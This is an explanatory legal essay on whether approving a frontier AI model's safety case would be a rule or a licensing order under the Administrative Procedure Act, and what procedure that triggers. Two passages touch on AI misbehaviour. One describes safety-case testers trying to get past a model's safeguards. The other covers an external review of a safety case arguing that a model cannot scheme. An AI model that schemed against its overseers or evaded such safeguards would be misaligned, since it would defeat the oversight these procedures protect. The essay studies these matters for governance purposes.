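# Would approving a frontier AI safety case legally require public comment?

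## What is a safety case, and what would public comment on one involve?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics in those industries argued that checking a design against fixed rules did not make companies consider everything that could go wrong. AI developers and researchers have since borrowed the idea for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

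If a US government agency had to approve a safety case before a company could release its model, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) alone would probably not require the agency to seek public comment first. The APA is the default law on how federal agencies make decisions. Under its best-known procedure, notice and comment, an agency must publish a proposal, take written comments and answer the significant ones. But Congress designed that procedure for rules, and permission for one company to release one model looks much more like a license, which the APA treats as an order rather than a rule. Another statute could require comment, and Congress has passed such statutes for some licensed activities.

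### Claims, arguments and evidence

The standard definition of a safety case, from the UK Ministry of Defence, is a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Two AI papers, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), adopt this definition. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, so the developer has to explain why its test results show that the system is safe enough, not just report them.

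A developer's top claim might be that its model cannot materially help an attacker build a weapon. That claim depends on smaller ones, namely that experts have worked out where an attacker would need help, that the developer's test tasks fairly represent that help, that the model does badly on the tasks, and that the testers tried hard enough to get its best performance. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as a record of the expert consultation, the evaluation results with the scripts that produced them, or a report from outside testers. Researchers call this an inability argument because it argues that the model is safe on the grounds that it is not capable enough to do the harm.

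Buhl and colleagues sketch how a safety case might state its objective and scope. In their example, risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and for some further training. Once the developer uses up those margins, it has to prepare a new case. They offer the sketch only to show the form, and do not suggest that such a case would be sound.

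Inability arguments work only until models become capable of serious harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case for an assistant that could, without safeguards, give meaningful help towards large-scale harm. Its top claim is that the safeguards keep expected harm below a set threshold. To support this claim, the imagined developer pays a team of testers to get around the safeguards and records how long they take. A quantitative model then uses those times to estimate how many would-be attackers would succeed. The developer also commits to keep testing after release and to correct the deployment within about a month if the estimated risk climbs towards the threshold.

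*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems. If so, a developer seeking approval for a leading model would have to base its safety case on the model's safeguards, and the agency would partly be approving promises about the company's later conduct.

### What an agency would do with one

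At present, the company decides whether its own safety case is adequate. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows deployment of a model that has reached one of the framework's dangerous-capability levels only after "the appropriate governance function", a body inside the company, finds the safety case adequate. Outside checking is growing. Six companies have told the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary.

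A regulator could take over both reviewing the case and making the decision. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), government bodies or accredited third parties examine a submitted case for completeness and consistency before approval. Carpenter (2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for schemes that set minimum experiments and make a government license depend wholly or partly on them. Carpenter doubts that the familiar model, the Food and Drug Administration, would transfer easily to AI, partly because it is hard to say what the regulated product is and partly because the harms are so uncertain.

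Suppose Congress has passed a statute that bars anyone from deploying a frontier model without approval from a new federal AI office. The statute has no provision for public participation. A developer finishes a model and submits a safety case for it. The office can accept the case, which lets the developer deploy the model, or reject it, which doesn't. It can also accept the case with conditions, most of which would come from the scope of the case. For example, the developer might have to offer the model only through its own servers, keep its monitoring running, and submit a new case after any substantial further training. This example is enough to work through most of the legal questions about public comment.

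The statute would also have to specify which models it covers. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

No US statute now requires this kind of approval. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal executive order of June 2026 gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a pending bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, so the question is partly about a law that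 does not yet exist.

Even so, in June 2026 the Trump administration restricted some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to delay one of its own. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls these actions a de facto licensing scheme.

### Notice and comment, step by step

If the AI office wanted to bind every developer to one list of what a safety case must contain, that list would be a rule in the ordinary sense, and section 553 of the APA would govern how the office made it. The official text of section 553 is in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*.

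The office begins by publishing a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must state the legal authority for the rule, either its terms or the subjects and issues involved, and the time, place and nature of the proceedings. Since a 2023 amendment, it must also give the web address of a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. The office can skip publication if it names the people subject to the rule and serves them personally. This is rarely practical for a rule covering a whole industry but would be easy for one that bound a single developer, so the public might not hear of a proposal even if it counted as a rule.

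The office must then let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments". In practice, anyone may comment, including a rival company or a retired biologist. Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days, and most collect comments on Regulations.gov, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

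Section 553 requires only "consideration of the relevant matter presented", but courts have read more into it. Under the working rule in the 2021 edition of the same Congressional Research Service overview, the agency must review the comments and respond to the "significant" ones. Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that would, if correct, call for a change. One chemist's letter showing that the office's list of required tests misses an obvious danger would be significant, while a thousand identical emails against AI might not be. The office could reject the chemist's point, but it would have to explain why.

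With the final rule the office publishes a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, together with its responses to the comments. A substantive rule then normally waits at least 30 days before it takes effect. Rules that relieve a restriction are exempt from the wait. (An approval lifts a ban on deployment, so it would have a fair claim to that exemption even if a court treated it as a rule.)

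A court can vacate a rule if the agency skipped a procedure that a statute required, so the office could not treat these steps as optional. But there are exceptions to notice and comment. Section 553 does not apply to matters involving a military or foreign affairs function, and the notice and comment steps do not cover guidance, meaning interpretive rules and policy statements. An agency may also issue a final rule without notice and comment if it finds good cause, for instance that comment would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. An office worried about weapons and cyberattacks might well use one of these exceptions.

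If the office used the same procedure for a single safety case, by choice or because another statute required it, it would publish a proposed decision and as much of the case as secrecy allowed. It would then wait for people to point out flaws in the case.

Something close to public comment on a safety case has happened once, without government involvement. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, and wrote up the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They had little contact with the company and worked mainly from the public text. They found that the case did not define the severe harm it was meant to rule out or make clear which uses inside Google it covered. One important premise was supported by an analogy where they had expected evidence. They judged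 that such gaps materially affected how far anyone could use the case to make a decision.

That is decent evidence that outsiders can find real faults in a safety case without access to the model. It is weaker evidence about public comment, because the reviewers followed a formal method and spent about four person-months in total, which few commenters would manage in a 30-day window. Even so, the reviewers lacked the hazard analysis that would normally support such a document.

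### Publication, hearings and party status

DeepMind published its safety case but did not have to answer the reviewers. Public comment differs from publication because it carries a right to a reply, and a transparency law can make many documents public without giving anyone that right. Even an invitation to comment may not secure a reply. When agencies use an exception to issue a rule quickly, they often ask for comments anyway, but GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* notes that they do not always respond. The public also cannot count on seeing the documents. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that September.

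Notice and comment does not require a public hearing where people speak in person. Under section 553, the agency takes written submissions "with or without opportunity for oral presentation". Lawyers also use "hearing" for a formal, trial-like proceeding, which the APA requires only where another statute calls for a decision on the record after a hearing. Agencies make the vast majority of rules through notice and comment instead, according to *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Garvey, 2017).

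Someone who intervenes in a formal hearing joins the case as a party, alongside the applicant and the agency's staff. Under section 554 of the APA, which covers these formal cases, the parties may submit facts, arguments and settlement offers, and if they cannot settle by consent, they get a hearing and a decision. A party can normally present its own evidence and, within limits, cross-examine the other side's witnesses.

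A commenter has none of these powers. If an advocacy group suspected that the developer's testers did not try very hard, it could seek to question them under oath as a party to a formal hearing. As a commenter, it could only put its suspicion in writing, and any answer would have to come from the AI office because the developer would have no duty to reply.

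## Is approving one model's safety case a rule or an order?

Approving one model's safety case would almost certainly be an order, so the comment procedure in section 553 would not apply. Section 551 of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a license to include an agency "approval", and an order to include licensing. There is a respectable argument that the approval would be a rule, because the definition of a rule is wide enough to cover a statement about a single company.

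### The definitions

Section 551(8) defines a license broadly, to include permits, certificates, registrations, charters, any agency "approval" and any "other form of permission". When the AI office in the running example accepts a developer's safety case, it lifts the ban on deploying one model, which is permission in the ordinary sense. The acceptance would still be a license if Congress called it a clearance, because "other form of permission" covers permissions under other names.

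AI policy papers also describe approval as licensing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes approval regulation as a licensing and certification framework in which a developer must make a safety case for release. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) sets out several possible forms, including one license for the whole process, separate licenses for hardware, training and deployment, or a deployment license that depends on how the company trained the model. All of these are permissions, so choosing one over another would not change its status under the APA.

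Under section 551(9), licensing includes the grant, denial, renewal, suspension and withdrawal of a license, as well as its "limitation, amendment, modification, or conditioning". The office would still be licensing if it required a developer to keep a model on its own servers, or changed the terms after further training.

Section 551(6) defines an order as an agency's final disposition "in a matter other than rule making but including licensing". The disposition can be negative, so a refusal is also an order. Section 551(7) defines adjudication as the process that leads to an order. The process doesn't require a judge or opposing sides, so an official who reads a safety case and signs a letter of approval has adjudicated. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, classifies licensing decisions as adjudication in its guide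 *Administrative Procedure Act*. The guide also describes informal adjudication, which has no trial-type hearing, as by far the most common form of government action.

Section 551(4) defines a rule as an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" that is meant to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, or to describe how the agency works. Under section 551(5), rule making is the process of formulating, amending or repealing a rule. The duties in section 553 apply only to that process, because they cover notice of "proposed rule making" and participation in "the rule making". The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), written soon after the Act passed, describes the section's purpose as guaranteeing the public a chance to take part in making rules. Section 553 has no counterpart for orders, so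 if the approval is an order, the office has no duty under that section to invite comments.

### The "particular applicability" objection

Suppose an advocacy group sued because the office had approved a model without a comment period. Its lawyers would probably start from the words "or particular" in section 551(4), which defines a rule. An approval of one model is an agency statement that applies to a particular company, takes effect in the future and implements the statute that created the office, so it fits the definition well if section 551(4) is read alone. The lawyers would also say that anything that meets the definition of a rule can't be an order, because an order is a disposition in a matter "other than rule making".

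This argument would make most licenses rules, including pilots' certificates, because every license has future effect and most go to a particular holder. The words "but including licensing" in the definition of an order would then cover almost nothing. Congress also defined licensing separately, listing eleven kinds of decision, and expressly classed it under orders. Courts generally avoid readings that leave a phrase meaningless and prefer specific provisions to general ones, and both principles favour the office here.

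Section 557 of the APA, on formal hearings, supports the same reading. It relaxes one of its requirements "in rule making or determining applications for initial licenses". If deciding on a first license were a kind of rule making, Congress would not have needed to mention initial licenses separately. The provision also slightly helps the other side, because Congress evidently thought a first license was enough like a rule to deserve the same flexible treatment. But Congress named licenses when it wanted to treat them like rules, which it did not do in section 553.

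The words "or particular" seem to be there to cover price-setting and corporate reorganizations. *Fundamental Concepts*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's 1947 manual, gives two examples of rule making that applied only to named companies: the Federal Power Commission setting future rates for one utility, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approving a corporate reorganization. The Administrative Conference of the United States thinks Congress wanted agencies to handle such matters under the more flexible procedures for rules, but calls the wording somewhat confusing. Its *Statement of the Administrative Conference on ABA Resolution No. 1* (1973) backed an American Bar Association proposal to delete "or particular" from the definition. The words are still in the statute, so the objection can still be raised.

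A more careful version of the argument relies on the second half of section 551(4), under which a rule also includes "the approval or prescription for the future" of listed items, including rates, wages, facilities, appliances and services. A company that sells access to a model arguably provides a service, so a lawyer could say that the office is approving a service for the future. In *Fundamental Concepts*, the Department of Justice acknowledged in 1947 that "approval" in the definition of a rule apparently overlaps with "approval" in the definition of a license. It thought that anything within one of the listed categories had to count as rule making. For other applications, it suggested looking at the factors the agency has to weigh. If they are the same as those for approving a corporate reorganization, the decision is more likely to be a rule.

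This is probably the best textual argument for comment on a single approval, but it is still weak. The same chapter ends with a list of proceedings that the department regarded as adjudication, including those for broadcasting licenses, airman certificates and certificates of public convenience and necessity. The last of these typically lets a named company run a service, such as a transport route, and the test for granting it is one of broad public policy. If that is licensing, then approving a named company's model under a safety test should be licensing too. The argument would be somewhat stronger if Congress told the office to weigh jobs or foreign competition alongside safety. A drafter could remove the doubt by stating in the statute that an approval is a license.

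The manual is the executive branch's own interpretation of the Act and does not bind courts, though the Administrative Conference of the United States still calls it the principal guide to the Act's structure and intent.

### Denver's taxes and the railroads' boxcars

The distinction between rules and orders is older than the APA and goes back to two disputes over Denver property taxes, in which owners claimed a constitutional right to a hearing.

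In the Supreme Court case *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. A city board divided the cost among the lots. Some owners objected in writing, for instance that the charges on individual lots exceeded the benefit. The city council then met without notifying them and confirmed the charges. The Court held that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Written objections were not enough, because before the charge became final, an owner had to have the chance to support an objection "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". The city did not have to hear the owners before it made the earlier decisions to pave the street and create the paving district.

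The second dispute affected the whole city. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), state officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and one owner complained that it had been given no chance to be heard. The Supreme Court ruled against the owner. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in its adoption, and that their protection lies in their power, immediate or remote, over the people who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* because it had involved a relatively small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

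Neither *Londoner* nor *Bi-Metallic* gives a member of the public a right to comment on an AI approval. The right in *Londoner* belongs to the person whose property is at stake, and the nearest equivalent here is the developer. Under *Bi-Metallic*, the Constitution doesn't entitle everyone to be heard on a general rule, so the public's right to comment on rules has to come from a statute, usually section 553. An outsider therefore has no constitutional right to comment on a single licensing decision, because the decision is about someone else. Section 553 doesn't provide one either, because the decision isn't general.

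The Supreme Court used this distinction to interpret the APA in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co.* (1973). The country had a chronic shortage of freight cars. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, decided that a railroad using another company's boxcar should pay an extra daily charge, partly so that it would return the car sooner. The Commission collected data from the railroads, published a tentative decision and gave everyone 60 days to respond in writing. Two railroads wanted an oral hearing and sued when they didn't get one.

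The Court ruled against the railroads. The charges applied to every railroad under the governing statute, and the Commission had not singled any of them out "based on its own peculiar circumstances". Some railroads thought the charges hurt them more than others, but that did not make the decision an individual one. The Commission's reliance on facts did not make it one either, because the Commission had used those facts to reach a general judgment about the future.

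The dispute was about how much of a hearing a rule requires, and the Court did not have to decide whether a license could be a rule. But its description of the boundary between rules and orders is still the usual starting point. The Court distinguished proceedings to make "policy-type rules or standards" from proceedings to decide "disputed facts in particular cases", and warned that the line "may not always be a bright one".

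### How courts draw the line now

To decide whether an agency's decision is a rule or an order, courts look at whether it depends on the facts of one case or on general policy, whether it concerns named parties or an open class, and whether it settles someone's present position or governs future conduct. No single factor decides every case. The closest precedent for a safety case is probably *National Biodiesel Board v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2016), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies.

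Fuel producers and importers had to keep records showing that the crops in their fuel came from land already in use before December 19, 2007. A 2010 regulation allowed them to follow a survey plan instead, with an independent body checking the supply chain, if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the plan. An Argentine trade association applied in 2012. The agency asked many questions, received seven addenda and approved the plan after about two and a half years. The plan resembled a safety case in that a private applicant used evidence and promises of outside checks to try to show that its own arrangements would keep a risk under control.

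American biodiesel producers had asked for notice and comment, and the agency had declined. In court they argued that the approval was a rule because it set "a new set of substantive standards for future conduct", applied indefinitely to many firms and involved several policy decisions. The D.C. Circuit disagreed and called it "a straightforward instance of adjudication". The agency had gone back and forth with one applicant over the details of one proposal. The approval covered only that association's program, and anyone else would have to apply separately. The court said it did not matter that some of the suppliers in the plan were still unknown, since on the producers' theory an agency could not license a shipment of cargo until it knew who would drive the truck.

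The comparison is imperfect because the EPA had already set the criteria for these plans in a regulation that went through notice and comment, and it relied on that regulation when it refused another round. An AI office that approved its first safety case without published criteria would be making more policy through the approval itself. That would help a challenger a little, although agencies have very broad discretion to choose between rules and orders.

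The same court reached the opposite result when an agency made a finding that was not about any applicant. Hunters could import African elephant trophies only if killing the animal would enhance the survival of the species. In 2014 and 2015, the US Fish and Wildlife Service found that the information about Zimbabwe's elephants did not support that conclusion. According to Justia's summary, *Safari Club International v. Zinke* (2017), the court upheld the substance of the findings but ruled that the Service should have gone through notice and comment first. The Animal Legal & Historical Center notes in its summary that the error was not harmless.

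In a follow-up case, the D.C. Circuit (2020) restated why the findings were rules. They did not settle a dispute between specific parties, they had no immediate legal consequences for any specific party, and the Service had not made them while refusing someone's import permit. The lack of immediate consequences presumably pointed to a rule, and so to more procedure, because an adjudication settles somebody's position immediately, whereas these findings would matter only once a hunter applied for a permit.

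Future effect is the least useful factor for classifying licenses, because every license has it. It is more useful to ask who could rely on the decision without filing their own application. The Administrative Conference of the United States used a similar idea in its 1973 statement. Under that statement, a smoke standard for an area is general even if the area has only one plant today, since another plant could open there. A rate is particular if an agency bases it on one company's capital needs and credit rating and limits it to that company. A decision that covers several companies can also be particular, if the agency clearly limits it to them. The statement was advice on a change that Congress did not make, and it treats single-company rates differently from the 1947 manual, but its test for an open class fits both the biodiesel case and the elephant case.

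### Five decisions by the AI office

These are the likely results for the AI office, assuming no other statute requires public comment and no exception in section 553 applies.

| Decision | Likely class | Does the APA require comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one model | Order | No |
| Approve a model and all its later versions | Order, if one developer holds the approval | Probably not |
| Exempt a class of small models | Rule | Yes |
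| Fix a numerical risk threshold | Rule | Yes |
| Declare one type of safety argument acceptable for everyone | Rule, if the declaration is binding | Probably |

To approve one model, the office has to decide questions such as whether the developer's testers tried hard enough and whether the model's safeguards work. The decision might affect millions of people, but section 551 classifies decisions by whom they apply to, and only this developer could use the approval.

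Approving all later versions is harder to defend because the office would be permitting models that nobody had built. The biodiesel case helps the office, though an unknown driver creates less uncertainty than an unknown model. A later version could be far more capable, and the safety case would contain no evidence about it. A court would probably treat that as a flaw in the office's reasoning, which can make an order unlawful, and not as a sign that the office had made a rule. The office could reduce the risk by treating each significant update as a license amendment, which section 551(9) expressly covers.

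If the developer released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the approval extended to any version anyone built from them, companies that had never applied would have permission. The approval would then start to look like a rule.

An exemption for small models covers an open class, since any developer could train one next year. The office might point out that the definition of a license includes "statutory exemption," but that phrase fits an exemption for a particular applicant better than one for a whole category. Some exemptions are also rules under Section 553, which lets a rule that "grants or recognizes an exemption" take effect without the usual 30-day wait but does not waive comment for it. An exemption for only three named models would probably be an order.

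A numerical threshold is the clearest rule of the five. If the office turned the risk figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch into a limit for every frontier model, it would need plenty of evidence, as the Commission did for its boxcar charges, but it would use that evidence to decide how much risk is acceptable from anyone's model. Mark and Scher expect the constraints on agency rulemaking to be among the largest obstacles to approval regulation. If single approvals are orders, those constraints slow general standards like this one but not each release.

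The status of a threshold for one named developer is less clear. If the developer already had a license, the office would be modifying it, which is licensing. If the developer had no license and had not applied for one, the threshold would not be part of a licensing proceeding. It might then be a rule, even though an approval is not, because it would be a statement of particular applicability and future effect that prescribes policy. Even so, the office could personally serve notice on the developer instead of publishing it.

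Finally, suppose the office announced that an inability argument is enough for any model that scores below a certain level on a list of tests. Like the Zimbabwe findings, this would settle a recurring issue for all future applicants outside anyone's application. If the office then treated the issue as settled when reviewing applications, it would probably have needed to take public comment first. It could call the announcement a declaratory order, since section 551(6) allows orders that are "declaratory in form", but a declaration with no applicant before the agency would have the same weakness as the Zimbabwe findings. The answer is less certain if the office issues the announcement as guidance it remains free to depart from, or if it accepts the argument while approving one developer's model and later applicants cite that decision.

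After it lost in court, the Fish and Wildlife Service withdrew its general findings and announced that it would make individual decisions through informal adjudication, according to Duane Morris' *Animal Rights Challenge to FWS Sport Trophy Decision Fails in D.C. Circuit* (2020). The D.C. Circuit held that the withdrawal did not require notice and comment. It did not rule on whether the new approach was lawful, because the group that challenged it lacked standing.

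## What must an agency do when it decides a single application?

An agency that decides applications case by case, as the Fish and Wildlife Service chose to do with elephant trophies, avoids the comment procedure but still has some duties. These are light for most licenses. The agency must decide within a reasonable time, briefly explain a refusal, and usually warn a license holder before revoking the license. It must hold a trial-like hearing only if another statute requires one. These minimum duties do not include asking the public for comments.

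### When a hearing has to be formal

Section 554(a) of the APA requires formal, trial-like hearings only when a statute requires the agency to decide a case "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". "On the record" means that the agency may rely only on the testimony, exhibits and papers in the case file.

Many statutes require a "hearing" or a "public hearing" without the words "on the record", and courts have disagreed about whether such a hearing has to be formal.

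The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, gave the most generous reading in *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978). A New Hampshire utility was planning a nuclear plant that would return its cooling water to the sea 39°F warmer. The water pollution statute allowed the EPA to relax its limits for a single plant after an "opportunity for public hearing". An EPA regional official refused the utility's application, the head of the agency reversed the refusal, and two environmental groups sued.

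The court held that the hearing had to be formal because the EPA was deciding disputed facts about one applicant, the kind of decision Congress had designed the formal procedure for. The judges presumed that a hearing in an adjudication is on the record unless the statute indicates otherwise. They feared that without that rule, the agency could decide the fate of an estuary "on the basis of evidence that a court would never see".

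In that case, the utility had supplied too little data on how much heat the local species could tolerate, and a panel of EPA advisers filled the gap by pointing to the scientific literature. The agency could not rely on that literature because nobody had put it in the record. By the same logic, an AI office holding a formal hearing could not base its approval of a model on a reassuring paper its engineers knew of unless someone first filed the paper, which would let the model's opponents challenge it. The court did not, however, give the parties an automatic right to cross-examine witnesses. Section 556(d) allows cross-examination only as far as a "full and true disclosure of the facts" requires.

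Five years later, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, took a narrower view in *City of West Chicago v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983). A company wanted to demolish six buildings and store contaminated soil at its closed thorium mill, which already held about five million cubic feet of contaminated waste. The Atomic Energy Act gave a right to a hearing to anyone whose interest the licensing might affect. The city wanted witnesses and cross-examination, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offered an exchange of letters.

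The court upheld the exchange of letters. It agreed that a statute can require a formal hearing without the exact words "on the record", but said that Congress must then show clearly that it wanted one. The court found no clear sign of that for this type of license.

The letters show what an informal hearing can involve. The NRC asked the city for its evidence, and the city replied with six objections. The company denied them all. The NRC then told the company to answer the two factual objections, and the city had a week to respond. The NRC's decision addressed all six. The city wanted more than this, but commenters can't demand that a company answer their factual objections.

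By the end of the 1980s, courts were largely letting agencies choose whether to hold a formal hearing. The D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. EPA* (1989) concerned orders to clean up leaks of hazardous waste. The statute provided for a "public hearing", and the EPA had decided that for many of these orders a company could submit documents and speak, but could not question witnesses. The court applied the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The court considered "hearing" ambiguous and said it would no longer presume that the word did or did not mean a formal hearing.

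The First Circuit, which had decided *Seacoast*, followed the same approach in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006). The EPA had abolished formal hearings for water discharge permits in 2000, and a power plant's owner relied on *Seacoast* to demand one. The court said it was not criticizing the reasoning in *Seacoast*, but that the earlier judges had only chosen the best reading of an unclear statute. It therefore deferred to the EPA's new reading.

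The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024, when it overruled *Chevron* and told courts to use their own judgment about what statutes mean, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. Old rulings that upheld particular agency actions remain precedents, but an AI office with a new statute could not count on the same deference. A court would probably return to the older cases, which did not depend on *Chevron*, and choose between the presumption in *Seacoast* and the requirement of clear intent in *West Chicago*.

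Courts seem more likely to follow *West Chicago*. Congress has known for decades that courts might not read the word "hearing" alone as requiring a trial, and it can write "on the record" when it wants one. But lawyers can again argue for *Seacoast*, and a dispute over a safety case would look a lot like the one over the warm water, with one applicant, contested technical facts, and experts who interpret the same data differently.

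### Three versions of the AI statute

In the running example, the statute that created the AI office doesn't provide for public participation. If it doesn't provide for developer hearings either, section 554 doesn't apply and approval is an informal adjudication. The office could read the safety case, ask the developer some questions, and decide.

If Congress told the office to decide "after a hearing", the office could probably choose a written exchange like the one in West Chicago, though with more legal risk than before 2024. The office would be wise to set out the procedure in a regulation first, because the NRC had no published rules for informal hearings in West Chicago, and the Seventh Circuit called the adequacy of notice a close question. The phrase "after a hearing" also doesn't specify who gets the hearing. The developer would have an obvious claim to one, but an advocacy group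 would want wording that covers outsiders, as some licensing statutes have.

If the statute required a decision "on the record after a hearing", the office would almost certainly have to hold a formal hearing. It might try to avoid this by invoking one of two exceptions in section 554(a). The first covers decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". Approval might qualify if the law made it depend only on a model's score in government tests, but a safety case also contains arguments and promises about safeguards, so it would be hard to show that the decision rested "solely" on tests. The second covers "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions". The office could invoke it if it feared that a model would help build weapons, but licensing a commercial product is quite different from conducting a military function.

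Even a formal proceeding has looser rules for an initial license than for most other cases. Section 554(d) normally bars an agency's investigators and prosecutors from advising on the decision in the same case, but not when the application is for an initial license. The engineers who examined the safety case could therefore help decide it. Section 556(d) lets an agency take the evidence for an initial license in writing, although the First Circuit refused to allow that in *Seacoast* because the statute provided for a public hearing.

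The NRC said a formal hearing for West Chicago would have required, among other things, a judge or a three-member board, exchanges of evidence before the hearing, transcripts, cross-examination and written findings. Only parties could use these procedures, so an advocacy group that failed to become a party might get nothing from the hearing.

### What the APA requires without a hearing

The minimum requirements for an informal adjudication come mainly from sections 555 and 558. Under section 555(e), in the National Archives text, an agency that denies a written application must promptly notify the applicant and give a "brief statement of the grounds". It need not give grounds if it is confirming an earlier denial or the reason is self-explanatory. The duty also covers denials "in part", so if a developer asked to release its model's weights and the agency only let it run the model on its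 own servers, the developer could expect a short explanation.

Section 555(e) doesn't require an agency to give reasons for an approval. The office would still be wise to write them down, because a court that reviews an informal decision needs to know why the agency made it. In *West Chicago*, the Seventh Circuit called this "crucial" and relied on a staff memorandum that gave the reasons for allowing the demolition.

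Section 558(c) requires an agency to decide a license application within a reasonable time and "with due regard for the rights and privileges" of interested parties and adversely affected persons, who could include the neighbours of a dangerous plant. The Seventh Circuit and three other appeals courts read it as requiring agencies only to complete, promptly and properly, whatever hearings another law requires. In 1977 the Seventh Circuit had read section 558(c) as independently requiring formal hearings, but it abandoned that reading in *West Chicago*.

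The same provision normally requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke the license. The notice must state the facts that might justify the action. The National Archives text makes exceptions for willful conduct and for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An AI office would presumably revoke approvals mostly for safety reasons, so it would often have an argument for skipping the warning, but it would have to show that safety required this. For example, a developer that had filed a monitoring report two weeks late would have a good claim to a warning.

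A judge who found these procedures inadequate could not require a comment period for that reason alone. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) that agencies may offer more procedure than Congress requires, but courts may not force them to, except under the Constitution or in extremely compelling circumstances. The case involved a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. The agency had followed the APA's procedure for rules, but the D.C. Circuit thought the subject called for more searching methods and set part of the rule aside. The Supreme Court reversed. It worried that if judges could decide afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a trial every time.

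In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court applied this principle to informal adjudication. The government's pension insurer had ordered LTV, a bankrupt steel company, to take back responsibility for pension plans that the insurer had terminated. An appeals court objected that the insurer had not shown LTV the material it relied on or given the company an adequate chance to reply. The Supreme Court held that section 555 sets the minimum for informal adjudication and does not require those steps. If the APA did not entitle LTV, the company that had to pay, to see and answer the evidence, an outsider who wants to comment on another company's safety case has a much weaker claim.

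Courts can still set aside an informal decision that is badly reasoned or ignores important evidence. An office that heard only from the developer would be more likely to make such a decision, which is a practical reason to invite comments even when the law doesn't require them.

### What a developer could claim under the Constitution

The Constitution can require more procedure than the APA, but due process protects only a person whom the government deprives of life, liberty or property. For a developer, the question is usually whether it has a property interest in an approval. Mark and Scher start from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a public university gave a professor no hearing or explanation when it declined to renew his one-year contract. He lost because a property interest requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement", not just a hope of renewal.

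A developer whose first application fails is in a similar position. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognise a property interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, though they warn that money already spent on development could create an expectation of one. Much would depend on the statute. If the office had to approve every model that met fixed criteria, a developer whose model met them could claim to be entitled to approval. That claim would be much weaker if the office could refuse whenever it judged the risk too high.

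Revocation is different because the developer already holds a license. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up security for the possible damages, without first considering whether they might be at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing on that question before the suspension. Mark and Scher infer that a developer might be entitled to a hearing on its own fault before it lost a license. They add that the government can act before a hearing in an emergency, for example to seize diseased food, and they expect courts to extend this exception to a dangerous model.

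They also suggest that licenses should lapse unless renewed, so that no developer is entitled to one indefinitely. Under section 558(c), however, if a company applies on time and in proper form to renew a license for a continuing activity, the old license stays in force until the agency finally decides. A developer already serving a model to the public could probably keep serving it while the agency considered the new safety case.

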